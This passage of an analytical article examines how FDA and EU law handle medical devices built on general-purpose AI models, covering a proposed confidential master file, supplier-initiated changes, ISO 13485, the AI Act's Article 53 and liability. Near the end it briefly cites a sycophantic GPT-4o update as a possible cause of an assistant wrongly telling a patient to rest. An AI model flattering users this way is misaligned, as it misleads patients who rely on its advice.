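| Notice of changes | Release notes, emails and a promised six months before retirement | A guarantee, since the last GPT-4o versions got 92 days |
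| Audit logs | Records of what the customer's staff did in its account | Records of what OpenAI changed in the model |
| Permission for medical use | A policy with conditions | Clear permission for advice that no clinician reviews |

A manufacturer can't use the benchmark scores in a medical device's risk estimate. GPT-5 scored 46.2% on the hard version of HealthBench, in which a language model grades answers against criteria that doctors wrote. That figure is the share of available points the model earned, including some for clear communication. It doesn't measure the proportion of emergencies the model recognises. The score might help a manufacturer decide which model to try first.

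The policy on medical use could cause more trouble, because it forbids using OpenAI's services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. An assistant that tells a patient to rest her sore calf, with no nurse reading the exchange, may well break that rule. OpenAI could then cut off access, and the assistant would stop working for every patient. A large customer may be able to negotiate different terms, but a small one usually has to accept the standard ones.

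### A confidential file for FDA

Makers of physical devices have long had a similar problem with materials. A catheter company may buy a coating whose supplier refuses to reveal the recipe. The supplier can send the recipe and its safety data to FDA in a device master file, then give the catheter company a letter that lets FDA consult the file. FDA reads the file when it reviews the catheter, but does not approve or reject the file itself. It raises any detailed questions with the supplier, so the recipe stays secret. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, compares this to a gel capsule whose maker will tell FDA the ingredients but won't tell the drug company that uses the capsule.

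In the discussion paper, FDA asks whether model suppliers could do the same through a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. According to Innolitics, FDA had already suggested the master file programme in the minutes of a 2024 consultation about a model intended as a component of another company's device.

According to Hall Render, the file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, the uses it supports, its known limitations and failure modes, and its guardrails. It might also include health benchmark results, broken down by subgroup, and commitments about updates and the availability of audit logs. One file could serve every device built on the same model, which would spare manufacturers duplicate work and help FDA's reviewers treat those devices consistently.

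The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that each manufacturer would still have to demonstrate independently that its own device is safe and effective. Device law authorises products for an intended use, and the model has no single intended use. The same model could be acceptable in an insulin app that uses it only to extract numbers from speech, but dangerous in one that uses it to choose the dose.

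Confidentiality creates a problem for models that it doesn't create for coatings. Suppose the supplier has found that its model underrates leg symptoms when the patient mentions recent exercise, and discloses this only to FDA. The assistant's manufacturer then has to write the risk analysis and design the controls without knowing about the flaw. An FDA reviewer could ask the manufacturer to test such messages, but only if the device came up for review. The makers of AI scribes and exempt decision support software would learn nothing, because they file no submission that could refer to the master file. It would make more sense for suppliers to keep architecture and training data in the confidential file and disclose failure modes and update commitments directly to their customers.

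### Why suppliers might not file

FDA also has doubts. Innolitics quotes Question 25 of the paper, which refers to suppliers' "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

Suppliers of general-purpose models have a weak incentive to provide evidence about them. A gel capsule maker sells to drug companies, so it loses customers if FDA can't assess its product, but medical devices are probably a very small part of a general model supplier's sales. Details of training data are also commercially sensitive, and copyright owners have sued several suppliers over the data they used.

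Suppliers can currently say that they don't intend their general models for use as medical devices, and FDA has largely accepted this. A supplier's lawyers might also object that this position would be harder to maintain if the company submitted a master file on its model's failures in health care for device manufacturers to cite. FDA could remove some of this worry by stating that it won't treat a master file as evidence of intended use.

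Innolitics is more hopeful and thinks suppliers could compete for medical customers by publishing the information FDA wants, perhaps in their model cards. This is plausible for companies that already sell to hospitals. If devices built on one supplier's model got through review noticeably faster, its competitors would have a reason to publish too. But if publishing is voluntary, the suppliers with the best results will do it first, and a manufacturer whose supplier doesn't publish will get little help.

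### Changes that the supplier makes

FDA's Question 24 is about changes that the model's supplier initiates. Covington reports that the agency mentions contracts and technical controls as possible ways for manufacturers to detect and respond to these changes.

Hall Render advises companies to check their contracts for versioning, audit rights, notice of updates, incident response and plans for losing the service. The contract should define "update" as any change that can alter what the customer receives, including changes to filters and server settings. Suppose the supplier tightens a filter on its servers that blocks messages about self-harm. A patient then writes to the clinic that she has taken twelve paracetamol tablets, and the filter blocks her message before the model can label it an emergency. The model's version has not changed, so a clause covering only new versions would not require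 the supplier to give notice.

Technical controls can partly replace a good contract. In 2023 OpenAI added a code to its developer interface that changes when the configuration behind a model changes. A manufacturer can learn from such a code when to repeat its tests, but not what to look for. The assistant's manufacturer could also count refused or blocked messages each day, which would reveal the new filter sooner if patients mentioned overdoses often.

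The strictest option Arnold & Porter describes for changes to the underlying model is FDA authorisation in advance. This works only if the manufacturer can keep using the old version while it waits. If FDA needs 90 days to authorise a new model and the supplier withdraws the old one sooner, the manufacturer can comply only by switching the assistant off.

A predetermined change control plan would avoid the wait, but Hall Render points out that changes to generative systems are hard to specify in advance. A manufacturer can't describe a model its supplier hasn't built yet, but it could describe the tests any replacement must pass, using the results from the original review as the baseline. FDA would then be authorising a procedure more than a list of changes, which goes further than the plan it accepted for UpDoc. FDA would also have to trust the manufacturer to run the procedure honestly.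 Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

### Rules that already apply

Two existing instruments are binding, unlike the proposed master file. ISO 13485, the quality system standard, sets requirements for how manufacturers control their suppliers. Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies directly to the suppliers of general-purpose models.

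| Instrument | What it compels | What it leaves out | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Device Master File (proposed) | Nothing | Disclosure to the manufacturer | Nobody, because filing is voluntary |
| ISO 13485 | Manufacturers must select and monitor suppliers according to risk | Any duty on the supplier | FDA inspectors and notified bodies |
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Suppliers must document models for companies that build on them | Defect reports and advance notice of changes | The European Commission |

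Under ISO 13485, the manufacturer must set criteria for choosing a supplier, check the supplier's performance and verify what it buys, all in proportion to the risk. The standard also calls for a written agreement, where applicable, that the supplier will give notice before making changes that affect whether the product meets the purchase requirements. This protection therefore depends on what the requirements specify. If they specify only the name of a model, the supplier would have to give notice of almost no changes.

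An inspector can cite the assistant's manufacturer for poor supplier controls but can't make OpenAI sign an agreement. Without an agreement, the manufacturer has to test more, choose a supplier with better terms or host a model itself. The standard has worked well enough for parts such as batteries, where a buyer can usually find another maker willing to sign. But only a few companies sell the most capable models, and a wrapper's manufacturer is a minor customer to all of them.

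Article 53 deals with this imbalance more directly by requiring suppliers of general-purpose models in the EU to keep documentation up to date and provide it to companies that want to build on the model. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and suppliers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

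Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the supplier's acceptable use policies, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. This would fill some of the gaps in the OpenAI table, particularly on training data. But the annex doesn't list error rates, test results or known defects. A manufacturer would have to argue that it needs them to understand the model's limitations, and the supplier could reply that they are trade secrets, which the Act protects.

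Suppliers that signed the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised to answer justified requests for further information, normally within 14 days. If a supplier refuses, the manufacturer can complain to the Commission, which can fine the supplier up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The notified body that certifies the device cannot fine the supplier.

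Free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. A manufacturer that hosts a small open model to avoid unannounced changes may therefore lose its legal claim to documentation. Article 25 of the Act would require a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. This requirement is one of the postponed high-risk duties, which the EU may still remove for medical devices.

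### Whether testing the finished device is enough

A manufacturer would not need evidence from the model's supplier if it could learn everything it needs to know by testing the finished device. There are good reasons to think it could. Regulators have approved drugs on the evidence of trials even though nobody fully understood how the drugs worked. And even the supplier can't predict from a model's architecture and training data how the model will label a message about a hot calf.

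Training data matter less than the long debate about them suggests. The supplier's list of sources could show whether the model was trained on a public benchmark, but the manufacturer can avoid that problem by writing its own test messages and keeping them private. If the manufacturer is concerned that the training data included too little Vietnamese, it can test the model on Vietnamese messages.

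Random testing can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose a certain detail appears in one message in 2,500, and the model gives the wrong label half the time when it does. The overall failure rate is then one in 5,000, and a test of 3,000 random messages would miss the problem about 55% of the time. If the supplier disclosed the detail, a test of just ten messages containing it would have a 99.9% chance of exposing the problem. The detail can be hard to guess, like the normal blood results that stopped ChatGPT Health from showing its crisis message.

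Suppliers are also better placed to notice patterns across products. A fault that affects one message in 50,000 would appear about once every five months in a clinic with 10,000 messages a month, and the staff would probably put it down to chance. Together, a hundred such clinics using the same model would see it 20 times a month. Someone would have to collect those reports, but the two binding instruments and the proposed file do not require manufacturers to send them to the supplier or the supplier to pass them on. FDA could do some of this itself if manufacturers named the model and version in the malfunction reports they already submit.

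After FDA's 2024 meeting, the American College of Radiology, whose members use AI devices, asked for both draft guidance on evaluating and monitoring foundation models and validation at each site that uses a product, according to RAPS. Asking for both seems right. Testing the finished device can substitute for knowing the architecture and most of the training data, but it can't reliably reveal rare defects the supplier already knows about, and its results are weak evidence about a version the supplier releases later.

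### Who is the developer?

Who holds the evidence also matters in the dispute over who should take the blame. The provider groups in Vaidya's report want to hold whoever is best equipped to evaluate a device responsible for it. With a wrapper, that argument points to two companies, because the manufacturer is better equipped to evaluate the assistant and the supplier is better equipped to evaluate the model. The demand to blame "developers, not doctors" therefore leaves open which developer is responsible.

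FDA holds the device manufacturer responsible for the underlying model, which gives the agency one company to inspect and, if necessary, penalise. Model suppliers have good reason to support this approach. Manufacturers have an interest in rules that make suppliers share more information, since otherwise they are responsible for a component they can't examine.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents both model suppliers and device manufacturers, asks FDA to judge performance under a defined intended use. When an application is built on a general-purpose model, the application's manufacturer defines that use, so this approach leaves the manufacturer to produce most of the evidence.

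The Chamber also wants the risk assessment to consider whether a human reviews the output and how qualified that person is. This is a reasonable way to describe risk, but it conflicts with what the provider groups want. If a doctor's review counts as a safeguard that lowers the device's risk, a mistake the doctor misses looks partly like the doctor's failure.

Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should be responsible for keeping their products working well, which in her experience is "not always happening". She said hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. This division of responsibility depends on what each party can do, and it can be extended to the model supplier. Suppose a sycophantic update like GPT-4o's leads the assistant to tell the woman with the sore calf to rest. If the supplier knew about the problem and didn't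 disclose it, the supplier bears much of the fault. If it gave notice and the manufacturer didn't repeat its tests, the manufacturer is to blame. A nurse who never saw the message couldn't have done anything about it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, so a model supplier could face a claim even though device law places no duties on it. An injured patient would still have to prove that the model was defective, but if her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This might include test results that the manufacturer of the finished product had never been able to obtain.
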